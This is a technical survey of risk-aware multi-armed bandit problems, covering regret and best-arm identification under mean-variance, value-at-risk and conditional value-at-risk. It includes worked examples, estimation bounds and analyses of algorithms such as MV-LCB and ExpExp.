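# Risk-aware bandits: regret minimisation and best-arm identification under mean-variance and value-at-risk

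## Bandit problems, risk measures and the three learning goals

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options with random rewards, without knowing at the start how good any option is. Each choice brings a reward and some information, so the learner must balance trying options out against using the one that has given the best rewards so far. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, trace the subject to Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials, where the options are treatments and the reward is a patient's recovery. Companies now use the same model to decide which version of a website to show.

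Most of the theory ranks options by their average reward, which can hide important risks. *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) describes a drug trial in which the drug with the best average result also kills a non-negligible share of patients. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the milder example of someone with an important meeting downtown, who may take a slightly slower route if its travel time varies less. Risk-aware bandit research keeps the sequential problem but replaces the average with a risk measure, a number that also reflects how much the reward varies or how bad the bad outcomes are. The three most important measures in this literature are mean-variance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk.

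### The model and the three goals

The model has K options, or arms. Arm i has a reward distribution with mean μᵢ, and the learner knows neither. In each round t the learner pulls one arm and receives one reward Xₜ, an independent draw from that arm's distribution, but does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Its choice may depend on every earlier choice and reward. Let T be the total number of pulls, or horizon, let Nᵢ(T) be the number of pulls of arm i, and let arm 1 be the arm with the highest mean. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ.

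The oldest goal is to keep regret low, a notion that Robbins introduced in 1952. Regret compares the learner's expected earnings with those of someone who knew the best arm from the beginning:

R(T) = T·μ₁ − E[X₁ + … + X_T] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

The learner pays the gap Δᵢ every time it pulls arm i, so it has to earn while it learns.

Sometimes the learning phase is only a test, and what counts is the choice at the end of it. A company may accept some lost sales for two weeks if it can then put the better website in front of a much larger audience. This is best-arm identification, and it comes in two versions. With fixed confidence, the learner receives an error level δ, pulls arms until it decides to stop at a random time τ, and names an arm. It must guarantee

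P(named arm ≠ best arm) ≤ δ, with E[τ] as small as possible.

Here the learner pays the same price for every pull, whichever arm it pulls. With a fixed budget, the learner makes exactly T pulls, names an arm, and tries to minimise

P(named arm ≠ best arm after T pulls).

In the fixed-budget setting, the learner's loss depends only on whether its final answer is wrong, not on the rewards it collects along the way. The learner stops when its pulls run out and doesn't have to certify its answer, whereas a fixed-confidence learner must determine when it has enough evidence to stop.

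The fixed-budget and fixed-confidence versions use different units, but *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conversion. If a fixed-budget algorithm errs with probability at most F·exp(−T/H), then T = H·ln(F/δ) pulls reduce the error probability to at most δ. H therefore serves as a difficulty score in both versions.

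### What the ordinary problem costs

This report compares all later results with those for the mean, most of which rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions with densities f and g, the KL divergence is the average of log(f(X)/g(X)) when X is drawn from f, which is the average evidence against g that one sample supplies. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²), so halving the gap between the means quadruples the number of samples a learner needs to tell the distributions apart.

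Lai and Robbins turned this into a lower bound on regret in 1985. In the form that Kaufmann and Garivier give, any algorithm whose regret grows slowly on every problem must pull each inferior arm i at least about log T / KLᵢ times, where KLᵢ is the divergence between arm i and a copy of it with its mean raised to μ₁. For normal arms the regret is then at least about

Σᵢ (2σ²/Δᵢ) · log T.

The argument behind the bound, which recurs throughout the field, compares the real problem with an imagined one that is identical except that an inferior arm i is slightly better than arm 1. A good learner must pull arm i rarely in the real problem and nearly always in the imagined one. Only rewards from arm i can distinguish the two, and each supplies KLᵢ of evidence on average. To confuse the problems no more than about one time in T, the learner needs about log T of evidence, which takes about log T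 / KLᵢ pulls. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the divergence is 0.02, so the learner must pull the worse arm about 50·log T times. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 460 pulls and a regret of 92.

That bound holds for one fixed set of arms as T grows. It gives little guidance when a gap is tiny, because the constant 1/Δ becomes very large while the loss from each wrong pull shrinks. A worst-case bound instead considers the hardest set of arms for each T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), prove that no algorithm can keep regret below √(KT)/20 on every problem. At least one arm receives fewer than T/K pulls, which is too few to tell whether it gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + √(K/T). If that arm is the better one, the learner loses about √(K/T) in most rounds, or √(KT) in total. So regret grows like log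 T when the arms stay fixed and like √T when the gap may shrink with the horizon. Both rates are attainable for the mean, though √T possibly with an extra logarithmic factor. Kaufmann and Garivier caution that the log T rate describes horizons so long that any sensible algorithm has already found the best arm. Before that, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T for a time.

For identification with fixed confidence the answer is nearly as tidy. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved that the expected number of pulls is at least a characteristic time times a factor close to log(1/δ), and built an algorithm, Track-and-Stop, that reaches this bound as δ goes to 0. The characteristic time has no simple formula in general. For normal arms it lies between

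S = Σᵢ 2σ²/Δᵢ²

and 2S, where the best arm enters the sum with the gap of its nearest rival. This is the "sum of one over gap squared" that turns up in almost every identification result. In the two-arm example with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the bound at δ = 5% works out at about 530 pulls. Regret scales with 1/Δ and identification with 1/Δ² for a simple reason: both need about 1/Δ² pulls of the inferior arm, but regret charges only Δ for each.

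With a fixed budget, the error probability of good algorithms falls exponentially in T, at a rate governed by a similar sum H. The exact rate is less settled, and *Open Problem* (Qin, 2023) listed it as unresolved when its fixed-confidence counterpart was fully known. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) showed that the task is significantly harder for a learner who does not know H beforehand, and that on some problems such a learner loses a logarithmic factor. The loss need not be much larger, because Balagopalan and colleagues convert any fixed-confidence algorithm with a guarantee of the usual log(1/δ) form into a fixed-budget one and lose only logarithmic factors.

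### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also supplied the idea behind most regret algorithms, the upper confidence bound, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts. The learner computes for each arm the highest mean that the data still make plausible, and pulls the arm for which this number is largest. For rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sub-Gaussian rewards), the number is

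(average reward of arm i so far) + √(2σ² · log t / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ counts the pulls of arm i up to round t.

An arm can have a high bound either because its rewards have been high, in which case pulling it is right, or because the learner has hardly tried it, in which case pulling it narrows the uncertainty. Each pull shrinks the second term, √(2σ² log T / Nᵢ). Once the estimates are about right, the learner keeps pulling an inferior arm only while this term exceeds the gap Δᵢ, which takes about 2σ² log T / Δᵢ² pulls. This is the Lai–Robbins number for normal arms. Where low scores are good, as with mean-variance, the learner instead pulls the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound.

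The width of the interval is the only part of this method that is specific to the mean. Replacing it with a bound on the error of an estimated risk measure gives a risk-aware version, so a large part of the theory is about estimation error.

### Mean-variance, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Mean-variance goes back to Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments, and Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, brought it to bandits. For an arm with mean μ and variance σ²,

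MV = σ² − ρμ,

and lower is better. The risk tolerance ρ ≥ 0 sets the exchange rate between the two. At ρ = 0 the learner just looks for the steadiest arm, and as ρ grows the problem turns into the ordinary one.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the reward. If F(y) is the probability that the arm pays y or less, then

VaR = the smallest y with F(y) ≥ α.

With α = 5%, the arm pays less than its VaR at most one time in twenty. Higher is better. VaR takes no account of how bad the outcomes below the quantile are, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, fills that hole by averaging them:

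CVaR = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile. This is the average reward in the worst α fraction of outcomes, and again higher is better. Finance texts and many bandit papers write the same quantities for losses, with α at 0.95 or 0.99 and low values good; a loss level of 0.95 corresponds to a reward level of 5%.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the integral equals the average of all rewards at or below the VaR when the distribution is continuous. The two can differ when the distribution has jumps. Their formula corrects the average by taking the probability-weighted sum of the rewards at or below the VaR, subtracting the VaR times the amount by which the probability of those rewards exceeds α, and dividing by α.

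*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and calls a measure with all four coherent. In terms of rewards, the first property is that an arm whose reward is at least as high as another's in every circumstance must not score worse. The second is that adding a sure amount to the reward raises the score by that amount. The third is that doubling the reward doubles the score. The fourth is that the score of two positions held together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk is never penalised.

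CVaR satisfies all four. VaR satisfies every one except the rule about combining positions. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give the standard counterexample. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose two independent loans each lose 1 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 5%, each loan has a VaR of 0, but together they lose something with probability 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of −1. VaR does satisfy the rule when rewards are jointly normal and α is below one half. Föllmer and Weber also question coherence itself, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much an investor scales it up.

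Mean-variance fails more basically because it violates the first property. For example, an arm that pays 0 or 4 on the toss of a fair coin never pays less than an arm that always pays 0, and half the time it pays more. Yet the coin-toss arm has mean 2 and variance 4, so at ρ = 1 its mean-variance is 2, against 0 for the other arm, and a learner who minimises mean-variance will prefer the arm that always pays 0. The same happens at any ρ once the prize exceeds 2ρ. This matters more to a bandit learner than the trouble with VaR, because a learner who pulls one arm at a time has to rank arms but is not building a portfolio. Ranking by mean-variance is harmless for normal arms with equal variances, but it can penalise arms for large, rare gains.

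### Three arms, four rankings

The measures rank arms differently even on simple problems. Suppose arm A's reward is normal with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and arm B's is normal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Arm C pays 1.2 with probability 0.96 and −5 with probability 0.04. We set ρ = 1 and α = 5%.

| | Mean | Mean-variance | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 1.0 | 0 | −0.645 | −1.06 |
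| Arm B | 0.8 | −0.64 | 0.142 | −0.03 |
| Arm C | 0.952 | 0.52 | 1.2 | −3.76 |
| Best arm | A | B | C | B |

For the normal arms, the 5% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 2.06 standard deviations below it, which gives the entries for A and B. Arm C returns −5 with probability 4%, just under α, so its 5% quantile is 1.2. Its worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% at −5 and another 1% at 1.2, and their average is (0.04 × (−5) + 0.01 × 1.2)/0.05 = −3.76. Averaging all outcomes at or below the quantile would instead give 0.952, the mean of the whole distribution, and wrongly make arm C look like the safest of the three.

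These rankings are sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Arm B has the best mean-variance until ρ reaches 4.2, after which arm A is best. Arm C is never best because it has a lower mean and a higher variance than A. The VaR of arm C drops from 1.2 to −5 as α falls from just above 4% to 4%. Its CVaR falls continuously, from −3.76 at 5% to −5 at 4%. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in α in general.

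The choice of measure also changes the gaps between arms. Arm C trails A by only 0.048 on the mean, so separating the two takes a great many pulls, but it trails B by more than 3.7 on CVaR. A risk measure can therefore widen a gap, though whether that makes learning easier depends on how noisy the estimate of the measure is.

### One pull, one run or many runs

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so adding up the means of the arms a learner pulls gives the same result as taking the mean of its total reward. Risk measures lack this property, and the result depends on which of three things the learner applies them to.

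Arm regret, which Cassel and colleagues call proxy regret, applies the risk measure to each arm's distribution separately. The gap Δᵢ is how much worse arm i is than the best arm under that measure. As in the ordinary bandit problem, the regret over T rounds is the expected sum of the gaps of the arms pulled, Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

Path regret applies the risk measure to the whole sequence of rewards from one run, treating the T rewards as a sample and computing their variance, quantile or tail average. It equals T times the difference between the score of that sequence and the score of a benchmark. Sani and colleagues use the sequence that the best arm alone would have produced as the benchmark. The general choice is the oracle, the best policy for someone who knows every arm's distribution.

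Risk can also refer to how the final total, X₁ + … + X_T, varies across many repetitions of the whole run.

Two algorithms from Sani and colleagues show how the three learning goals differ. One arm always pays 0 and the other always pays 1, and the aim is to minimise variance (ρ = 0). The alternating algorithm pulls the two arms in turn, while the committed algorithm picks one arm by coin toss and keeps to it. Each arm has zero variance, so both algorithms have zero arm regret. Within a run, the alternating algorithm's rewards have variance 1/4, which gives a path regret of T/4, while the committed algorithm's rewards never vary and its path regret is 0. Across runs, the alternating algorithm's total reward is always T/2, while the committed algorithm's is either 0 or T, with a standard deviation of T/2. The path regret of T/4 comes entirely from switching between arms with different means,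 an effect Sani and colleagues call exploration risk. Exploration variance is a more literal name, since the switching adds variance to the reward sequence.

Which of the three to use depends on who bears the risk. If each pull is a different patient, the risk lies in the single reward. If an income has to be steady from month to month, it lies in the sequence of rewards, and for an investor who checks the account only at the end, it lies in the total. Sani and colleagues point out that the arm with the smallest risk in one pull need not be the best choice over many, and the three arms illustrate this. In a single pull, C has the best VaR at 5%, followed by B and then A. Over 100 pulls of the same arm, the 5% quantile of the total is about 83.6 for A, 76.6 for C and 73.4 for B. The total grows in proportion to the number of pulls but its spread grows only as the square root, so with enough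 pulls the arm with the highest mean also has the highest 5% quantile. Nearly all the bandit literature on VaR and CVaR works with single arms or single runs, and its guarantees do not carry over to totals.

### Estimating a quantile and a tail average

Mean-variance is easy to estimate. For rewards between 0 and 1, Sani and colleagues bound the error by (5 + ρ) times the usual confidence width for the mean, so the bound also shrinks like 1/√n with n samples. VaR and CVaR are harder to estimate because they depend on the lower end of the distribution, where samples are scarce.

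The basic tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let Fₙ(y) be the fraction of n samples that are at most y. Then

P( max over y of |Fₙ(y) − F(y)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²),

whatever the distribution. With probability 1 − δ the whole empirical curve therefore lies within ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one, and the sample quantile at level α lies between the true quantiles at levels α − ε and α + ε. If ε is larger than α, there is no quantile at level α − ε and the lower limit is empty. At α = δ = 5% the learner needs about 740 samples before the inequality gives any lower limit at all.

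An error of ε in probability produces an error of about ε/f in the VaR, where f is the density of the reward distribution at the quantile. At the 5% quantile, the density is 0.103 for arm A and 0.258 for arm B. After 10,000 samples ε is 0.0136, so the estimated VaR is within about 0.13 of the true value for A and about 0.05 for B. The inequality covers all quantiles at once, and its bound is loose for any single quantile in the tail. In large samples the standard error of A's sample quantile is about 2.1/√n, against 1/√n for its average, so estimating its VaR takes four to five times as many samples as estimating its mean to the same precision. Tan and colleagues note that error bounds for VaR necessarily contain a constant like f, and an algorithm that needs explicit confidence widths has to know this constant or work without it.

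Arm C shows what happens when there is no density. Its distribution function is flat at 0.04 between −5 and 1.2, so the sample VaR at 5% is either −5 or 1.2. It is −5 whenever at least 5% of the draws are disasters, which happens in 37% of samples of size 100, about 7% of samples of size 1,000, and almost none of size 10,000. At α = 4% exactly, more data do not help, because the sample quantile keeps jumping between the two values forever, a result that Acerbi and Tasche quote. The average of the worst 4% of the draws, however, converges to the true CVaR of −5.

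CVaR is thus the more stable quantity, but estimation errors can grow by a factor of 1/α. Tan and colleagues show that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most 1/α times the area between their distribution functions. For rewards in an interval of length 1, an error of ε in the empirical distribution function can therefore become an error of ε/α in the CVaR. At α = 5%, the error can be 20 times larger, and offsetting this can take 400 times as many samples. A second bound in their survey assumes that the density near the quantile stays above some η > 0, and the number of samples it requires grows with 1/(α²η²). The η appears because the proof estimates the quantile first, and their general bound for sub-Gaussian rewards does not involve it.

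The factor of 20 is an upper bound, which arm C reaches and arm A does not. For arm A, the standard error of the sample CVaR is about 2.5/√n, two and a half times that of the mean, because a normal distribution spreads its variance over the whole range. In arm C, all the variance comes from the rare disaster. Its mean is 1.2 minus 6.2 times the probability of disaster, and its CVaR is 1.2 minus 20 times that product, so any error in the estimated probability affects the CVaR 20 times as much as the mean. The standard error of the sample CVaR is therefore about 24/√n, against 1.2/√n for the mean, and is still 0.24 after 10,000 pulls.

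Heavy-tailed rewards make the problem worse because the average of the worst outcomes then depends on a few extreme values. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrast this with VaR, for which strong error bounds hold without any assumption about the tail. Such bounds are harder to obtain for CVaR, and most algorithms that rely on them need to know in advance a range for the rewards or a limit on how heavy their tails are.

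## Mean-variance regret and the cost of switching arms

For arm regret, replacing the mean with mean-variance changes little, and the usual confidence-bound methods still work. Path regret is harder because of exploration variance. Sani and colleagues posed this problem and proposed the first two algorithms for it. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, established that the best achievable path regret grows like log T for a fixed set of arms, as in the ordinary problem. In the worst case it grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T in the ordinary problem. Over a million pulls, ignoring constants, the worst-case regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary problem.

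### What a wrong pull costs

Suppose the learner pulls arm i Nᵢ times in a run of T pulls, and let X̄ be the average of all T rewards. Sani and colleagues split the variance of the sequence into a part within arms and a part between them:

variance of the sequence = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/T)·Vᵢ + Σᵢ (Nᵢ/T)·(X̄ᵢ − X̄)²,

where X̄ᵢ and Vᵢ are the average and the variance of the rewards that came from arm i. The second sum is the exploration variance, and it is zero if the learner stays with one arm throughout. With two arms whose means differ by Γ it is about N₁N₂Γ²/T², which adds N₁N₂Γ²/T to the cumulative path regret. If arm 2 is the wrong arm and the learner pulls it rarely, N₁/T is close to 1 and the total is about N₂Γ². Each wrong pull therefore costs about Γ² on top of the gap Δ.

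Sani and colleagues did most of their analysis on a simplified upper bound, which with two arms counts the exploration variance four times. Vakili and Zhao replaced it with an exact formula, and a short calculation reproduces it. Let μ* and σ*² be the mean and variance of the arm with the best mean-variance, and let Γᵢ = μᵢ − μ*. It helps to measure deviations from μ*, which is fixed, instead of X̄, which depends on everything the learner did:

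Σₜ (Xₜ − X̄)² = Σₜ (Xₜ − μ*)² − T·(X̄ − μ*)².

On average, a pull of arm i adds σᵢ² + Γᵢ² to the first sum on the right: the arm's own variance plus the squared distance of its mean from μ*. Subtracting ρ times the total reward gives the cumulative mean-variance of the run. A run that pulls only the best arm has an expected score of (T − 1)σ*² − ρTμ*, and the difference between the two is

path regret = Σᵢ E[Nᵢ]·(Δᵢ + Γᵢ²) − T·E[(X̄ − μ*)²] + σ*².

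The last two terms nearly cancel when the learner pulls the best arm almost all the time, because X̄ is then the average of about T rewards with mean μ* and variance σ*². Each pull of a wrong arm then contributes Δᵢ + Γᵢ². The subtracted term matters only when wrong arms make up a sizeable share of the pulls, because X̄ then moves away from μ*.

This formula measures regret against the best single arm. Vakili and Zhao instead use the oracle, which can do slightly better than any single arm over a finite horizon. They prove that the oracle's advantage is at most a constant when the best arm is unique and at most of order log T in general, so the growth rates below hold for both benchmarks.

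For arms A and B of the earlier example, with ρ = 1, arm B is best, the gap is 0.64 and the means differ by 0.2. A pull of A therefore adds 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to path regret, and exploration variance is only 6% of that. A pull of C adds 1.16 + 0.02, or about 1.18. The share due to exploration variance changes with ρ, because the gap between A and B is 0.84 − 0.2ρ as long as B is best. At ρ = 4 the gap is 0.04, the same as Γ². At ρ = 4.2 the arms tie, but an occasional switch from one to the other still adds 0.04. Exploration variance is negligible again for much larger ρ, such as ρ = 100, where A is better by 19.16. It is zero when all arms have the same mean, and path regret then behaves like ordinary regret with differences in variance as the gaps.

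### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The first algorithm of Sani and colleagues, MV-LCB (mean-variance lower confidence bound), carries the upper-confidence-bound idea over to a score where low is good. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner pulls the arm with the smallest value of

(estimated mean-variance of arm i) − (5 + ρ)·√(log(1/δ)/(2Nᵢ)).

The 5 allows for error in the estimated variance and the ρ for error in the estimated mean. Sani and colleagues set δ = 1/T², which makes the subtracted term (5 + ρ)·√(log T/Nᵢ) and requires the learner to know T beforehand. Vakili and Zhao's version, MV-UCB, instead subtracts b·√(log t/Nᵢ), where b is a constant that depends on ρ and on the tails of the rewards. Because t is the current round, the learner does not need to know the horizon.

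The learner keeps pulling a wrong arm only while twice the width of its interval exceeds the gap. With high probability this gives

Nᵢ ≤ 4(5 + ρ)²·log T/Δᵢ² + 1.

Multiplying by Δᵢ + Γᵢ² and summing over the arms gives a path regret of order log T, but the constant is large. With ρ = 0 and a gap of 0.1, the bound on the number of wrong pulls is 10,000·log T, which exceeds T until T reaches about 117,000.

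Sani and colleagues did not get as far as log T in 2012. For their simplified regret they proved a bound of that order. (They quote it as (log T)², but the squared term in their theorem shrinks as T grows.) They then bounded the difference between the simplified regret and the true path regret by a term of order √(KT log T), so their guarantee for the true regret was only √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The √T comes from one loose step in the proof, which replaces the number of wrong pulls with T. Vakili and Zhao do not need this step because their formula for the expected regret is exact. When the best arm is unique, their bound for MV-UCB is

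Σᵢ (4b²·log T/Δᵢ² + 5)·(Δᵢ + Γᵢ²) + a constant,

with the sum over the wrong arms and a slightly different first term when a gap is very large.

No sensible learner can improve on the order log T. Vakili and Zhao consider learners who, for some α below 1, pull each wrong arm at most T^α times on every problem. The argument that Lai and Robbins used for the mean then shows that such a learner pulls wrong arm i at least about (1 − α)·log T/KLᵢ times, where KLᵢ is the divergence between arm i and the best arm. Each of those pulls costs Δᵢ + Γᵢ², so the regret is at least about

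(1 − α)·Σᵢ (Δᵢ + Γᵢ²)/KLᵢ · log T.

The proof covers single-parameter families of distributions, as Lai and Robbins's original proof did. The upper and lower bounds have the same order but different constants. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms using random draws from a posterior distribution, gets closer to the lower bound's constant. Tan and colleagues report that for normal arms it matches a lower bound as ρ tends to 0 or to infinity.

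Vakili and Zhao also impose a strict tail condition, that the squared deviation of a reward from its mean is sub-Gaussian. This holds for bounded rewards but not for normal ones, though they indicate that minor changes extend the results to normal rewards. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (Hu, Charpentier and colleagues, 2022) treats all sub-Gaussian rewards directly. Its rule, RALCB, widens the interval by a term proportional to log t/Nᵢ to allow for the heavier tail of the estimated variance. RALCB does not require the horizon in advance either, and its regret is of order log T when the best arm is unique. The paper also states this bound for tied arms, but a very simple example shows that it fails there.

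### When two arms tie

The example, from Sani and colleagues, uses the two arms with constant payments described earlier, which tie at ρ = 0, but with a difference of Γ between the payments. After any number of pulls, the estimated mean-variance of both arms is exactly 0. The only difference between their indices is the width of the interval, which is larger for the arm with fewer pulls, so the learner pulls the two arms in turn until the end, just like the alternating algorithm. The exploration variance is then

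(T/2)·(T/2)·Γ²/T = TΓ²/4,

a loss of Γ²/4 in every round. The exact formula gives the same result. Its first term charges the T/2 pulls of one arm TΓ²/2, and its second term subtracts TΓ²/4 because X̄ lies halfway between the two payments.

MV-LCB keeps exploring to find the better arm, and on this problem that exploration is the only source of regret. In the ordinary bandit problem a tie is harmless, because arms with the same mean give the same expected total however the learner divides its pulls.

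The difficulty remains when rewards are random. Arms A and B tie at ρ = 4.2, and a learner who divides its pulls evenly between them loses about 0.01 per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. The same can happen without an exact tie, because the learner needs about log T/Δ² pulls to separate two arms with gap Δ. If Δ is below roughly √(log T/T), it is still dividing its pulls when the horizon ends. So for every T there is a pair of arms with a unique best arm on which MV-LCB has regret proportional to T. This is consistent with the log T bound, which holds only when the arms stay fixed as T grows.

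### Exploring first, then committing

The second algorithm of Sani and colleagues, ExpExp (exploration-exploitation), has two phases. In the first, the learner pulls every arm τ/K times. In the second, it commits to the arm with the smallest estimated mean-variance for the remaining T − τ rounds. The learner can break ties arbitrarily because it doesn't switch arms after choosing one. Only the first phase contributes to the exploration variance, which is at most of order τ.

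The length τ has to balance two costs. A longer first phase costs more exploration variance, and a shorter one makes it more likely that the learner commits to a wrong arm. The probability that an arm with gap Δ looks best after τ/K pulls falls roughly like exp(−(τ/K)·Δ²), so the expected loss from committing to it is about

T·Δ·exp(−(τ/K)·Δ²).

This is small when Δ is tiny, because the mistake adds little regret, and also when Δ is large, because the mistake is rare. It peaks at Δ = √(K/(2τ)), where it is of order T·√(K/τ). For a fixed number of arms, the exploration loss τ and the commitment loss T/√τ are equal when τ is of order T^(2/3), so the total is also of order T^(2/3). Sani and colleagues prove a bound of order K·T^(2/3) for every set of arms. Their theorem sets τ = K·(T/14)^(2/3) and has a constant of 2, while the proof in their appendix gives K·(T/4)^(2/3) and a constant of 3.

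With two arms and a million rounds, the theorem's setting gives about 3,400 exploratory pulls. On the two arms with constant payments, ExpExp then has a regret of about 1,700·Γ², against 250,000·Γ² for MV-LCB. On easy problems MV-LCB does better in the long run, because ExpExp's exploration grows as T^(2/3) even when a few hundred pulls would have shown which arm is best. Sani and colleagues suggest replacing ExpExp's uniform first phase with a best-arm identification method such as successive rejects, which drops the weakest arms in stages.

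Vakili and Zhao describe an interleaved version, MV-DSEE, named after deterministic sequencing of exploration and exploitation, a method for the ordinary problem. A schedule fixed in advance spreads the exploratory rounds over the horizon, and in all other rounds the learner pulls the arm with the best estimate so far. They propose using either T^(2/3) exploratory rounds, which gives worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), or f(T)·log T exploratory rounds, where f grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. The second choice gives regret of order f(T)·log T for any fixed set of arms, and they state that this includes sets with tied arms.

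Both claims hold if the learner explores first and then stays with one arm, which is the version that Sani and colleagues analysed. This commitment protects the learner more than the exact number of exploratory pulls does, because ties become a problem again if the exploration is spread out. New samples can change which of two tied arms has the better estimate, and a learner who always follows the current leader then switches arms again, possibly after pulling the old leader for half the horizon. The proof for f(T)·log T assumes that every arm except one gets only about that many pulls, which is false for an arm that ties with the best and leads about half the time.

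### Why the worst case is T^(2/3)

The order T^(2/3) is a property of the problem and not only of ExpExp, as a comparison of two costs shows. Suppose two arms differ by a fixed Γ in mean and by a small Δ in mean-variance. Finding out which is better takes about 1/Δ² pulls of each. Each pull of the wrong arm costs about Γ², however small Δ is, so learning costs about Γ²/Δ². If the learner instead commits without learning, it is wrong about half the time and then loses Δ per round, or TΔ in total. The problem is hardest when these two costs are equal, which happens at

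Δ ≈ (Γ²/T)^(1/3), where both costs are about Γ^(2/3)·T^(2/3).

For the mean, each wrong pull adds only Δ to the regret, so the 1/Δ² exploratory pulls add 1/Δ. This equals TΔ, the regret from pulling the wrong arm in every round, when Δ = 1/√T, and both are then √T. As the gap shrinks, exploration takes more pulls but each adds less regret, whereas under mean-variance the regret per pull does not shrink.

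The standard proof of the √T bound fails because of the same difference. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) divides the arms at a threshold ε. Arms with a gap below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, and the others add at most about (K/ε)·log T, so choosing ε = √(K·log T/T) gives a regret of order √(KT·log T). Under mean-variance, arms with a gap below ε can add more than εT.

A rule that explores and then commits also has regret of order T^(2/3) in the ordinary bandit problem if the learner doesn't know the gap between the arms, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Successive elimination, which tries all the remaining arms in rounds and drops those that are clearly worse, improves on this rate in the ordinary problem. No algorithm can improve on it for path regret under mean-variance.

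Vakili and Zhao prove this with two versions of one problem, again with ρ = 0. In both versions, arm 1 is normal with mean 3/4 and variance 3/16 − 4Δ², and arm 2 pays either 1 or 0. In version F, arm 2 pays 1 with probability 1/4 + 2Δ, so its variance exceeds arm 1's by Δ. In version G, that probability is 1/4 − 2Δ, and arm 2's variance is smaller than arm 1's by Δ. Arm 1 is therefore best in F and arm 2 is best in G, while the means stay about 1/2 apart and Γ² stays near 1/4.

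Only pulls of arm 2 help the learner tell F from G, and each supplies about 43Δ² of evidence. Let n be the expected number of pulls of arm 2 in version F, where it is the wrong arm. If n is much smaller than 1/Δ², the learner behaves almost identically in the two versions. Since every pull is wrong in one of them, the larger of the two regrets is at least about

(T·Δ/4)·exp(−43·n·Δ²),

minus a term of order log T. If n is larger, the learner has paid for its information, because those n pulls cost at least a constant times n·Γ² in version F. With Δ proportional to T^(−1/3), both TΔ and 1/Δ² are of order T^(2/3), so the regret is of that order whatever n is. The learner could still avoid the exploration variance in F by pulling arm 2 nearly all the time, but it would then lose Δ in nearly every round, which again adds up to T^(2/3).

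For ρ above 0, Vakili and Zhao use the same construction with a larger variance for the normal arm, so the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3) for every finite ρ. As ρ grows, mean-variance approaches the ordinary problem, and for fixed arms the bounds approach the ordinary ones. The worst-case rate doesn't change because the arms can depend on ρ. Even at a very large ρ, some pair of arms has a difference in variance that almost exactly offsets ρ times the difference in means.

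### The simulations

Sani and colleagues first tested MV-LCB on two normal arms with ρ = 0, averaging over 500 runs. The arms had means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.05 and 0.25. The gap is 0.2 and Γ² is 0.25, so more than half the regret from a wrong pull comes from exploration variance. The per-round gap and exploration terms both fell towards zero at the same rate, as the theory predicts.

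They then compared the worst cases of MV-LCB and ExpExp. One arm had mean 1.5 and a variance between 0 and 0.25, and the other had a mean between 0.4 and 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. For each horizon, up to 250,000 rounds, they evaluated each algorithm on the pair of arms where it did worst. The regret per round of MV-LCB settled at a constant, while that of ExpExp kept falling. Choosing the hardest case separately for each algorithm fairly tests a worst-case claim, but it doesn't show how often such arms occur.

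A third experiment is closer to ordinary use, with 15 arms and values of ρ from 0 to 10. In a configuration with mostly large gaps, MV-LCB approached the best arm faster than ExpExp. In a configuration with smaller gaps, ExpExp eventually did better for some values of ρ.

Vakili and Zhao simulated only MV-UCB, so their paper does not test its T^(2/3) result for MV-DSEE experimentally. With four normal arms (means 0, 1, 2 and 3, standard deviations 1, 1, 2 and 2), a lower ρ gave steadier rewards with a lower average, because the arm with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is best for ρ below 1.5 and the arm with mean 3 is best above that. In a second experiment, they used two arms with means 0.5 apart, set ρ = 1 and varied the mean-variance gap. Regret rose as the gap shrank.

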